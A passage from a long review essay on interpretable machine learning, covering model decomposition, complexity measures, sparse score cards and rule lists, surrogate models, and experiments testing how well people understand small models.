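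Molnar also worries about extrapolation. In *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) propose shuffling a feature only within subgroups of similar cases. They stress that people must be able to understand what a conditional score is conditional on, which is easier with a few described subgroups than with a statistical model of every feature.

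### Decomposing models with correlated features

When features are correlated, the variance also can't be divided cleanly among the terms. Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA (2007) weakens the zero-average condition, requiring only that each term be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. The term for x₁ and x₂ therefore can't contain anything either feature could explain alone, but two main effects may still be correlated with each other.

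With the correlation of 0.5, the example splits into a constant of 1.5, main effects of 2x₁ and x₂, and an interaction of 3x₁x₂ − 1.5. Of the total variance of 13.75, the main effects account for 4 and 1, and the interaction accounts for 6.75. The remaining 2 comes from the correlation between x₁ and x₂, and there is no obvious reason to assign it to either feature.

Until recently, these terms were hard to compute. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) proved that each term is a weighted sum of known functions, made by dividing polynomials by the density of the data. A program can estimate the weights by ordinary least squares, using only the model's predictions. The proof requires every combination of feature values within the overall range to have some minimum probability. Apartment data do not meet this requirement if no apartment of 30 square metres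 has five rooms.

Ferrere and colleagues tested the method on six data sets with between 8 and 81 features. Main effects, with pairs added where needed, recovered at least 85 percent of the variance in every model's predictions. Some of the missing variance must come from estimation errors rather than interactions among three or more features, because the method recovered only 94 percent for a neural additive model of California house prices, and that model has no interactions.

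*Unifying local and global model explanations* argues that people can interpret a whole model only if it consists of parts with few features. But a model made of such parts can still have many of them. A model of bike rentals with eight features has 8 main effects and 28 pairs, which together recovered 92 percent of the variance for boosted trees. For a model of superconductors, the 81 main effects alone recovered 86 percent.

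*midr* (2025) describes another decomposition, which chooses the smaller terms to leave as little variation as possible unexplained, though the solution may not be unique. ALE plots of one feature, two features and so on also add up to the full model. They are easier to compute and do not require the joint distribution of the features, but they do not divide up the variance.

### Measuring a model's complexity

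If a model is easier to explain when it has few interactions, people could take this into account when they choose a model. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl proposed three measures for this purpose, in a paper included in Molnar's dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022):

- The number of features used. A program replaces a feature's values with others from the data and counts the feature if any prediction changes.
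- Interaction strength, which is the share of the variance in the predictions that the ALE main effects fail to reproduce. In the two-feature example with independent features it is 9/14, or 0.64.
- Main effect complexity, which is roughly the number of parameters needed to approximate each ALE curve with straight segments. The average gives more weight to features with larger effects, and a model whose curves are all straight lines scores 1.

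Interaction strength and main effect complexity can differ between models that predict equally well. On data about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a random forest and a support vector machine had the same error, but the forest had an interaction strength of 0.30 and a main effect complexity of 1.7, compared with 0.12 and 1.0 for the support vector machine. The support vector machine would therefore be easier to summarise with one number per feature.

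More often, simplicity reduces accuracy. The researchers searched for models that predict the quality of white wine on a scale from 0 to 10, and kept the 27 that offered the best compromises between error and the three measures:

| Model | Average error | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, deep | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Boosted trees, shallow | 0.52 | 11 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
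| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |

The most accurate model has the same interaction strength as the invented example, so its 11 average curves leave out almost two thirds of the variation in its predictions.

The measures describe the function a model computes and, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl acknowledge, ignore the model's structure. A short decision tree can score badly on both interaction strength and main effect complexity, although a person can read it in a few seconds. Interaction strength also combines interactions of every size, so a value of 0.20 could come from a few pairs of features, which a reader can plot, or from groups of five, which is more than the participants in the bar-graph experiment could interpret. A fourth measure, the number of features in the largest important interaction, would correspond more closely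 to the limit on what people can interpret.

### Is a ranked list enough?

A list of the five most important features is short enough to remember, and readers can use it to answer some questions. It could help the scientist in Doshi-Velez and Kim's galaxy example, provided the importance score suits the scientist's question. It can also reveal that a model relies on a feature it shouldn't, and help readers choose which curves to look at first.

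But very different models can have the same scores. Changing the example to f = 2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂ leaves every variance, permutation, retraining, SAGE, SHAP and H² score unchanged, but changes every prediction by 6. The prediction falls from 6 to 0 when both features are +1, and from 0 to −6 when both are −1. Someone who knew all the scores could not tell which of the two models they had, or whether raising x₂ increases the prediction when x₁ is +1.

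The terms of the decomposition contain this information because they add up to the model. A reader who knows the two main effects and the interaction can work out all four predictions. With more features, the reader has to either ignore small terms and lose some accuracy, or learn more terms than anyone can remember at once.

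## Can a model be made small enough to grasp whole?

Designers can limit a model's size while they train it. People can then read the exact model in full, although it may predict less accurately than a larger one. Designers can also keep a large model and train a small one to imitate it, but people then read only an approximation of the large model.

### A price for every extra term

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the smallest error. To get a sparse model, designers add a penalty for size and minimise the sum:

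training error + λ × size

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes λ, the penalty per term, as the error a designer would accept to have one term fewer. If λ is 0.01, a term stays in the model only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. A five-term model with 20 percent error scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 of an eight-term model with 18 percent error. With a hard cap of eight terms and no penalty, the larger model would win because its error is lower.

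The size of a linear model is usually the number of nonzero weights. Minimising this number is difficult because a program has to search through combinations of features. There are about 505 million ways to choose six features out of 87, even before choosing their weights. A common shortcut, the lasso, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. It is much faster, but its model can be less accurate than the best one of the same size, and the weights are not round numbers.

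*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) presents SLIM, a method that minimises the share of misclassified cases plus a penalty for each non-zero weight. It allows only whole-number weights, for example from −10 to 10, and designers can also cap the number of non-zero weights, for example at ten.

Rounding the weights of an ordinary model is easier but can ruin it. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, tried this on a model that predicts whether someone will open a bank account after a marketing call. All the weights rounded to zero, so the model gave everyone the same 11.9 percent probability. Their RiskSLIM method found a useful model with five whole-number weights for the same data.

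RiskSLIM builds models that predict probabilities instead of a yes or no. It can often prove that no model within the designer's limits is better than the one it found. If that model still fits the data poorly, the designer knows that the limits are too strict.

### Adding up a score card

With doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, Ustun and Rudin used RiskSLIM to predict whether a patient in intensive care would have a seizure in the next 24 hours. They had 5,427 recordings of patients' brain activity and 87 features. They capped the model at six features and required the sign of each weight to agree with medical knowledge. The result is a score card called 2HELPS2B, filled in here for an invented patient:

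| Item | Points if present | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern with a frequency above 2 hertz | 1 | 0 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 | 1 |
| Lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta or bilateral periodic discharges | 1 | 0 |
| Patterns with fast or sharp activity on top | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 4 |

A second table converts the total into a risk:

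| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a seizure | Under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | Over 95% |

The patient's risk is therefore 73 percent. Without the earlier seizures, it would be 50 percent. The risks follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), so a point adds more risk in the middle of the scale than at either end.

Few useful models are this easy to grasp whole. The six items can combine in 64 ways, but there are only eight possible totals. The name also helps doctors remember the items, because 2H, E, L, P, S and 2B stand for the six in order. Molnar's definition also requires knowing how the predictions are distributed, and for that a doctor would still need to know how common each item is. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports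 that a history of seizures was the most common item when the card was applied to 670 recordings from one hospital unit.

Small whole numbers also make a model easier to put into words. The doctors later asked for a card with at most four features. On that card, a score of 2 or more means the patient has brief rhythmic discharges, lateralised periodic discharges or epileptiform discharges. A model with weights of 0.91, 0.03 and 0.61, like one that Ustun and Rudin trained for comparison, would be much harder to sum up in a sentence.

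### Three rules instead of 130 factors

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person checks from top to bottom. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It came from CORELS, a program that minimises the error plus a penalty for each rule. The list predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
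- anyone with more than three prior offences

The rule list predicts no arrest for anyone its three rules don't cover. All three rules lead to the same prediction, so their order makes no difference. When rules lead to different predictions, each one applies only to the cases that the earlier rules missed, so a reader cannot interpret the tenth rule without the previous nine. A long rule list can therefore be hard to understand even if each rule is short.

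These three rules were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess defendants. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if staff get 1 percent of entries wrong, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. With 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is 73 percent.

### The two sizes of a tree

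The ten-level tree in the first section was large as a whole but quick to use. If every branch splits at every level, each extra level doubles the number of end points, or leaves, but adds only one question to each prediction:

| Levels | Questions in the whole tree | Leaves | Questions per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 63 | 64 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 10 |

The size of the whole tree and the number of questions per prediction correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. Which one matters depends on what people want to know. Someone can read ten answers to learn why a ten-level tree rejected one loan application, but may have to read all 1,024 leaves to learn whom it rejects in general.

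In a linear model, the number of parameters and the number of multiplications per prediction both grow with the number of features. A linear model with 1,000 features has 1,001 parameters and needs 1,000 multiplications per prediction. A neural network with two features and one hidden layer of three units has 13 parameters and needs nine multiplications. The network is smaller by both measures, which illustrates Lipton's point that a small neural network can be more transparent than a large linear model.

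A model's structure also affects how well people can understand it. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, points out that a change in a feature has the same effect everywhere in a linear model, while one leaf of a decision tree gives no information about the other leaves. Räz concludes that people can understand trees only while they are small, and that this understanding declines gradually as the trees grow.

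In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) propose judging a model instead by whether a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output. Their example is a Naive Bayes model that classifies text as positive or negative from thousands of separate words. Anyone can look up a word's weight and see what removing the word would do. Molnar used a large Naive Bayes model as an example of a model nobody can comprehend whole. Both views are reasonable, because a person can answer any single what-if question about the model without grasping the whole.

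### Curves for single features and pairs

Additive models can be more flexible than linear ones without losing this advantage. Weld and Bansal describe a version that also includes some pairs of features:

prediction = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

This is the functional decomposition from the previous section without any terms for three or more features. Each single-feature term is a curve and each two-feature term is a coloured map, so people can plot the entire model without averaging anything away. No interaction involves more than two features, which is within the limit of three suggested by the experiment with bar graphs. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a well-known program for training such models, builds the curves and maps from small decision trees.

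Weld and Bansal's example is a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its age curve rises steeply after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. Weld and Bansal suggest that doctors may treat patients in their late eighties less aggressively and make a special effort for those who reach 100. The model also has the misleading asthma effect described in the first section. A doctor who notices it can set the asthma term to zero, or the designers can add a feature for recent treatment by a lung specialist and retrain the model.

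The model has 56 terms, so nobody is likely to keep all of it in mind. It is decomposable, because a doctor can study and correct one term at a time, but it is too large to simulate mentally. Weld and Bansal warn that an additive model with too many features can be overwhelming. Designers can limit the number of pairs, but a model that includes every feature will have at least as many terms as features.

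### Where do the limits come from?

Rudin justifies sparsity with psychology, writing that people "can handle at most 7±2 cognitive entities at once". She cites Miller's paper and a later one by Cowan, whose title uses the number "four" instead. Neither psychologist tested people on models. A score card also stays in view while someone uses it, unlike Miller's lists.

Other limits are practical. The doctors who asked for a seizure card with four features wanted it to be easy to check and use in intensive care. Ustun and Rudin also trained a card with five features, which ranked patients slightly better. But the improvement was not worth it, because the extra feature could require a doctor to check many patterns in the recording. The time each item took to check mattered more here than the number of items.

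Billa and colleagues limited decision trees to six levels because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A full tree with six levels has 64 leaves, 16 times as many as Honegger thought a person could handle. Billa and colleagues used the number of nodes or non-zero weights to estimate how hard a model is to understand. They did not test anyone's understanding, so their limits do not show at what size people stop understanding a model.

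### What small models cost in accuracy

In the seizure data, the smaller models ranked patients by risk less accurately. Ustun and Rudin measured this with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has a seizure than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The card with four features scored 0.801, the one with six scored 0.819, and an ordinary model with 26 weights scored 0.845. The four-feature card also had to meet several other requirements, so its size does not explain the whole difference.

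*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 data sets. EBMs had the highest average AUC, 0.919, just ahead of two kinds of boosted trees at 0.917. Two compact models designed for the study averaged 0.911 and 0.905, about 0.01 below the EBMs.

Averages can hide large differences between problems. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. On one of its seven data sets, logistic regression, the standard linear model for classification, scored 0.70 and boosted trees scored 0.72. On another, the scores were 0.36 and 0.97. A decision tree scored 0.93 on the second, so another simple type of model may work where a linear model fails, although a tree can also be large.

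The broadest comparison comes from a public leaderboard introduced in *TabArena* (2025), which rates methods by how often they beat one another. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means that a method should win about 91 percent of the time. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the ratings of 99 methods on 51 data sets. In this table, the gap is how much lower the best method's error was, on average:

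| Method | Rating for classification | Gap | Rating for numerical predictions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated method | 1,929 | 4% | 2,395 | 1% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1,340 | 20% | 1,422 | 11% |
| EBM | 1,268 | 23% | 1,105 | 17% |
| Linear model | 1,027 | 33% | 397 | 39% |

These ratings imply that boosted trees should beat an EBM on about 60 percent of classification problems and 86 percent of numerical ones. The numerical ratings are less certain because they come from only 13 data sets, but Billa and colleagues found a similar pattern on 216 data sets. EBMs and short formulas found by a search program did best on numerical predictions and linear models did worst, while most of the interpretable methods performed about equally well on classification.

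The top methods on the leaderboard are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on many tables. They are now far ahead of boosted trees, the usual standard for judging simple models, so an EBM can match boosted trees and still be well behind the best available model. An EBM is also not necessarily small, so its ratings do not show how much accuracy a model the size of the seizure card would lose.

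### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin argues that when the features are meaningful, such as age or number of prior offences, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones, so people don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model was just as accurate and won a prize.

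Rudin's explanation is that limited data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of an event. With 1,000 test cases, for example, a measured accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so it can be hard to tell whether one model is really a point better than another. If the set of nearly equally accurate models is large and varied, Rudin expects it to contain at least one simple model.

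The argument gives designers a reason to look for a simple model but does not guarantee that they will find one, because a large set could consist entirely of complicated models. Success also depends on how much accuracy they will give up, and judging by the leaderboard, a linear model would be too inaccurate for many numerical problems. Under the Rashomon effect, several simple models can also be equally accurate but use different features, in which case a person who understands one of them has not learned which features matter in the world. Rudin sees this variety as useful, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

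The search is less of an obstacle than it used to be. CORELS found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Ustun and Rudin gave RiskSLIM 20 minutes on each of six data sets. It found accurate cards for all six but proved its card was the best possible for only two.

### When the features are pixels or words

Images are a harder case because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, none of which means much alone. Rudin agrees that a sparse model of pixels makes no sense, and instead describes neural networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, such a network might match the bird's head to that of a known clay-colored sparrow and its throat to another sparrow's, then add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But the comparison takes place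 in a layer at the end of an ordinary network, so a person can follow the final sum and still not know how the earlier layers caused two heads to be rated as similar.

Each word in a text has a meaning, so a model that adds up a weight for each word is easy to inspect. But because it ignores word order, it gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score.

Designers can keep a model small by first turning raw data into a few meaningful features, but a person or a program has to extract those features. The seizure card is small partly because neurologists with extensive training turn a recording from 16 places on the scalp into answers to a few questions. If a neural network answered the questions instead, the card would be just as short, but most of the model would be inside the network.

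### Training a small model to imitate a large one

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate a complex one. A program runs the complex model on a set of inputs and then trains, for example, a small decision tree to reproduce its predictions instead of the true outcomes. For numerical predictions, people can measure the fidelity of the surrogate with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − fᵢ)² / Σ(fᵢ − m)²

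Here fᵢ is the complex model's prediction for case i, sᵢ is the surrogate's prediction, and m is the complex model's average prediction. A surrogate that matches the complex model on every case scores 1, and one that always predicts m scores 0.

Take the earlier model that multiplies floor area by the number of rooms, and two trees that imitate it. The smaller tree asks only whether an apartment is larger than 70 square metres. The larger tree has three questions, all about floor area:

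| Apartment | Model's price (thousands) | Tree with one question | Tree with three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m², 1 room | 30 | 65 | 30 |
| 50 m², 2 rooms | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| 90 m², 4 rooms | 360 | 480 | 360 |
| 120 m², 5 rooms | 600 | 480 | 600 |
| Fidelity (R²) | | 0.85 | 1 |

The smaller tree has a fidelity of 0.85, although its price for the smallest apartment is more than double the model's. The larger tree matches the model exactly on these four apartments but never uses the number of rooms. For an apartment of 50 square metres with one room, it predicts 100 thousand, while the model predicts 50 thousand. A reader of the tree would conclude that the number of rooms does not matter, but doubling it doubles the model's price.

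For yes-or-no predictions, people often measure fidelity as the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model agree. Suppose a model approves 900 loan applications and rejects 100. Three very different surrogates can all agree with it in 90 percent of cases:

| Surrogate | Approvals reproduced | Rejections reproduced | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
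| Makes 50 mistakes of each kind | 850 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 90% |
| Rejects 100 people too many | 800 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% |

People the model rejected are the most likely to ask for an explanation. The first surrogate is always wrong about them, and the third is always right. Reports of fidelity should therefore include separate figures for the cases that matter most.

### Is an approximate explanation worth having?

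Rudin objects to using surrogates to explain important decisions. If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, people cannot know whether to trust it in a particular case. A surrogate may also make the same predictions as the model from different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well by using race, even though the model does not.

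Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She thinks COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Even if she is right, that would not settle whether the scores are fair. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

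Lipton is more sympathetic to explanations that do not show how a model works, because people give explanations of their own decisions that others find useful without knowing how their brains produced those decisions. Weld and Bansal add that designers can use whichever model is most accurate and explain it with a surrogate. They accept that a short explanation will leave things out, and recommend interactive explanations that let people ask for more detail until they are satisfied.

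Rudin's argument is hard to answer when a designer can choose which model to use. A small tree that closely imitates a large model will usually be almost as accurate, so the designer can use the tree itself and avoid the approximation. An auditor examining another company's model does not have that choice, but can use a surrogate to learn roughly what the model does and where the imitation is poor, then test the model directly on those cases.

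## How well do people understand models when tested?

The case for small models depends on people understanding them better than large ones. Researchers have tested whether they do by showing people a model and asking them to work out its predictions, correct its mistakes or rate how hard it is to read. The results depend on the model's size, but also on its form and the question people have to answer.

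### Guessing what a model will predict

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The final version of the paper appeared in 2021. Online participants in the United States estimated the prices of apartments in one part of New York with help from a linear model. One version of the model had two features:

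predicted price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × floor area in square feet − 260,000

The other version kept these three parameters and added weights for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Everyone saw the model's predictions and all eight features of each apartment, but only some people saw the weights. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction to the nearest 100,000 dollars, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

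In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A separate group estimated the prices without a model.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Judging by the published test statistics, they outperformed the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, so a typical member of this group did better than roughly four in five of the others. With eight features, people who could see the weights guessed slightly worse than those who could not. The same statistics imply that showing the weights reduced the error by about 0.6 standard deviations with two features and increased it by about 0.2 with eight.

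The weights stayed on the screen, so forgetting them cannot explain why people struggled with the eight-feature model. For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, many people can work out the smaller model's prediction in their heads: 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = 840,000. The larger model requires six more multiplications, and people who earned a flat $2.50 may not have bothered to do them. The larger model also had a negative weight for the number of rooms, like the apartment formula in the first section, and the researchers thought some participants might have taken this for a mistake.

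Some people seem to have learned the smaller model. In a pilot for a later experiment, participants who had seen its weights made first estimates unusually close to its predictions before seeing them.

However, being able to guess the model's predictions did not help people use them better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a two-feature model with its weights departed from its predictions about as much as people who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. People with a model made smaller errors than people without one, but on average their errors would have been smaller still if they had copied its predictions.

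The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country. The results were almost the same. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. Their own price estimates were also the furthest from the model's predictions and had the largest errors. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, but finding the same pattern twice makes it less likely to be due to chance.

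### Correcting a bad prediction

Both versions of the model add $350,000 for every bathroom, even in an apartment with one bedroom. To test whether people would notice a mistake like this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which both versions priced at about $1.5 million.

People lowered this price less when they could see the weights. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. In a milder case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. Seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from that prediction. People with no model estimated the apartment's price better than people with one.

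The researchers suggested two explanations. The weights might have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. People who could see the weights might also have correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, and kept their own estimate close to that guess.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved their estimate towards the model's prediction. Someone who goes from 700,000 to 800,000 dollars when the model predicts 900,000 has moved halfway. People moved about equally far whether the model had two visible weights or eight hidden ones. This time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

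The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the distraction explanation. It used only the two-feature model and didn't ask participants to guess its predictions. Half the participants saw a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes less than people who didn't, as before, by about 0.35 standard deviations, but there was no significant difference among those who saw the warning.

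Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that visible weights can cause information overload. But this model has only three parameters, which is within even Cowan's limit on working memory. More likely, the display drew attention to the two features in the formula and away from the number of bedrooms, which the formula leaves out. The warning may not have removed the effect completely. For one of the two unusual apartments, a difference about half as large remained, although it could be due to chance.

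### What makes rules slow to read

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested small models made of if-then rules rather than linear models. Participants used the rules to choose food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long.

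They varied the number of rules from two to ten, the number of items in each rule's outcome, and how often the same condition appeared. They also varied the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that appeared several times and sometimes had a name of their own. This table shows how much each addition slowed down correct answers:

| Addition | Extra seconds with medicines | Extra seconds with food |
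|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each outcome | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The effect of new concepts was clear in both tasks, but the effect of repeated conditions could be due to chance. None of the additions clearly reduced accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer on harder rules instead of making more mistakes.

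Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of giving it a name. A name saves effort as a chunk only once a person has learned it, as with Miller's codes for binary digits, and these participants had to look up each name. The staged explanations of Merry and colleagues may therefore save effort only after the reader has learned the intermediate concepts.

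The type of question affected accuracy more than the size of the rule set did. In the experiments on the number of rules, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge whether changing one input would change the answer than to work out a single answer, and their odds of being correct were at least three quarters lower.

Earlier studies had also found that how well people understand models depends on more than the models' size. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people judging credit applications were more accurate with decision tables than with other kinds of model. They also cite 2011 research by Allahyari and Lavesson in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand.

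### Following a worksheet without a mistake

Written instructions should help, because people then only have to do one step at a time. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, using decision trees, logistic regression and small neural networks trained on synthetic data with two, three or five features. For logistic regression and the neural networks, participants got a worksheet with a blank for the result of every multiplication and addition.

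Each person worked out one yes-or-no prediction from each kind of model. They then had to say what the model would predict if one feature changed slightly, without filling in a new worksheet. The researchers recruited 1,000 people and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best:

| Model | First prediction correct | Prediction after a change correct | Both correct |
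|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These scores are low, given that people who guess are right half the time. If everyone who did not know the answer guessed, only about 27 percent of participants worked out the first prediction of the logistic regression, compared with 54 percent for trees.

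Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. A tree takes about three operations per question, so a path with five questions takes 17 and a path with ten takes 32. As the number of operations increased, people took longer, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Participants consistently could not handle the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a single prediction. But no tree or logistic regression was that large, so the difficulty could come from the type of model as well as its size.

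Section two argued that a person with paper can work through a linear model of almost any size, but these results show that many people make mistakes even with five features or fewer. Part of the problem may be the last step of logistic regression, which converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)).

More recent research supports this. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, found that even skilled participants could not reliably work out the output of small logistic models from their parameters. People were much more accurate when the researchers replaced the S-shaped curve in the last step with straight segments. The seizure card avoids this calculation by listing the risk for each score.

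### A formula that rates other formulas

Counting all operations equally gives a poor measure of a formula's difficulty if some operations are harder than others. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) estimated how much each kind of operation contributes to difficulty. They generated 1,000 random formulas and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions were about the output at given inputs, and others were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether its output is ever negative.

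The researchers sent the survey to university departments and posted it on Reddit and Twitter, and received 2,672 answers from 334 responses. They multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, and fitted this score, as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × special operations − 4.5 × nested special operations

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Special operations are those beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as cosines. They count as nested when one is applied directly to the result of another.

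The apartment formula has two variables, three constants and four operations, so its size is 9 and its score is 79.1 − 1.8 − 2 = 75.3. Adding two features would lower the score to 71.7, while taking the cosine of the floor area instead would lower it to 71.2. By this measure, one cosine makes the formula harder to understand than two extra features do.

The formula is only a rough guide. It explains about half the variation in the scores, and the researchers fitted it to just 73 groups of answers. It also fails for large models, predicting a negative score for a linear model with 44 features.

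### Remembering weights and rules

Molnar's claim is about holding a model in short-term memory, but most participants in these experiments could look at the model while they answered. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also tested people when they could not see the model. They trained neural networks to predict whether a wine was good and whether a mushroom was edible, each from six features.

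Their 340 participants learned about one of these networks from a surrogate. Some saw a linear model with three or six weights, others a decision tree with two or three levels, and others a mixture of both. Each person predicted the network's output for 40 cases, with the surrogate visible for some and hidden for others. After each case, they were shown the network's prediction. The surrogates agreed with the network in 90 percent of the cases used.

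People found decision trees hard to remember. For mushrooms, their accuracy fell from 79 percent with the tree in view to 64 percent from memory, and for wine it fell from 75 to 64 percent. People who learned weights were about as accurate from memory as with the weights in view. Their accuracy from memory was 72 percent for wine, but for mushrooms it was only 66 percent even with the weights in view.

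Giving people six weights instead of three, or a tree with three levels instead of two, made no significant difference. This does not necessarily mean people can memorise six weights exactly. In an earlier study for the same paper, 24 students thought aloud as they worked. Some multiplied weights by values, but others remembered only whether each feature pushed the total up or down and checked whether its value was high or low. One remembered the weight of only one feature.

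A rough idea of the weights is often enough for a yes-or-no prediction, because only the sign of the total matters. It would be less useful for predicting a price, which may be why the number of features mattered more in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Rawshan and colleagues also had only about 28 people for each combination of data, surrogate and size, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

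In another task, people had to change one feature so that the network's output flipped. For wine, they succeeded in 44 percent of cases after learning weights and 27 percent after learning a tree. As in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, questions about changes were harder than questions about a single prediction. Some errors may also have come from the surrogates, because a change that flips the surrogate's output does not always flip the network's.

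The easiest kind of model to use therefore depends on the data and the task. Trees were clearly the easiest in the study by Slack and colleagues, but weights worked better for wine. People can also make different decisions with the same model when it is presented differently. In *What do we even know about interpretability?* (2024), Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people one model either as logical rules or as a score. People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole-number weights with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Whole numbers make a score easy to add up, but they may also make people trust it too much.

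### The effort of reading a curve

Designers of additive models usually show people curves instead of weights. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people how much mental effort such curves take to read. The participants rated 144 curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of peaks and valleys in a curve explained 86 percent of the variation in the average ratings:

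effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + peaks and valleys)

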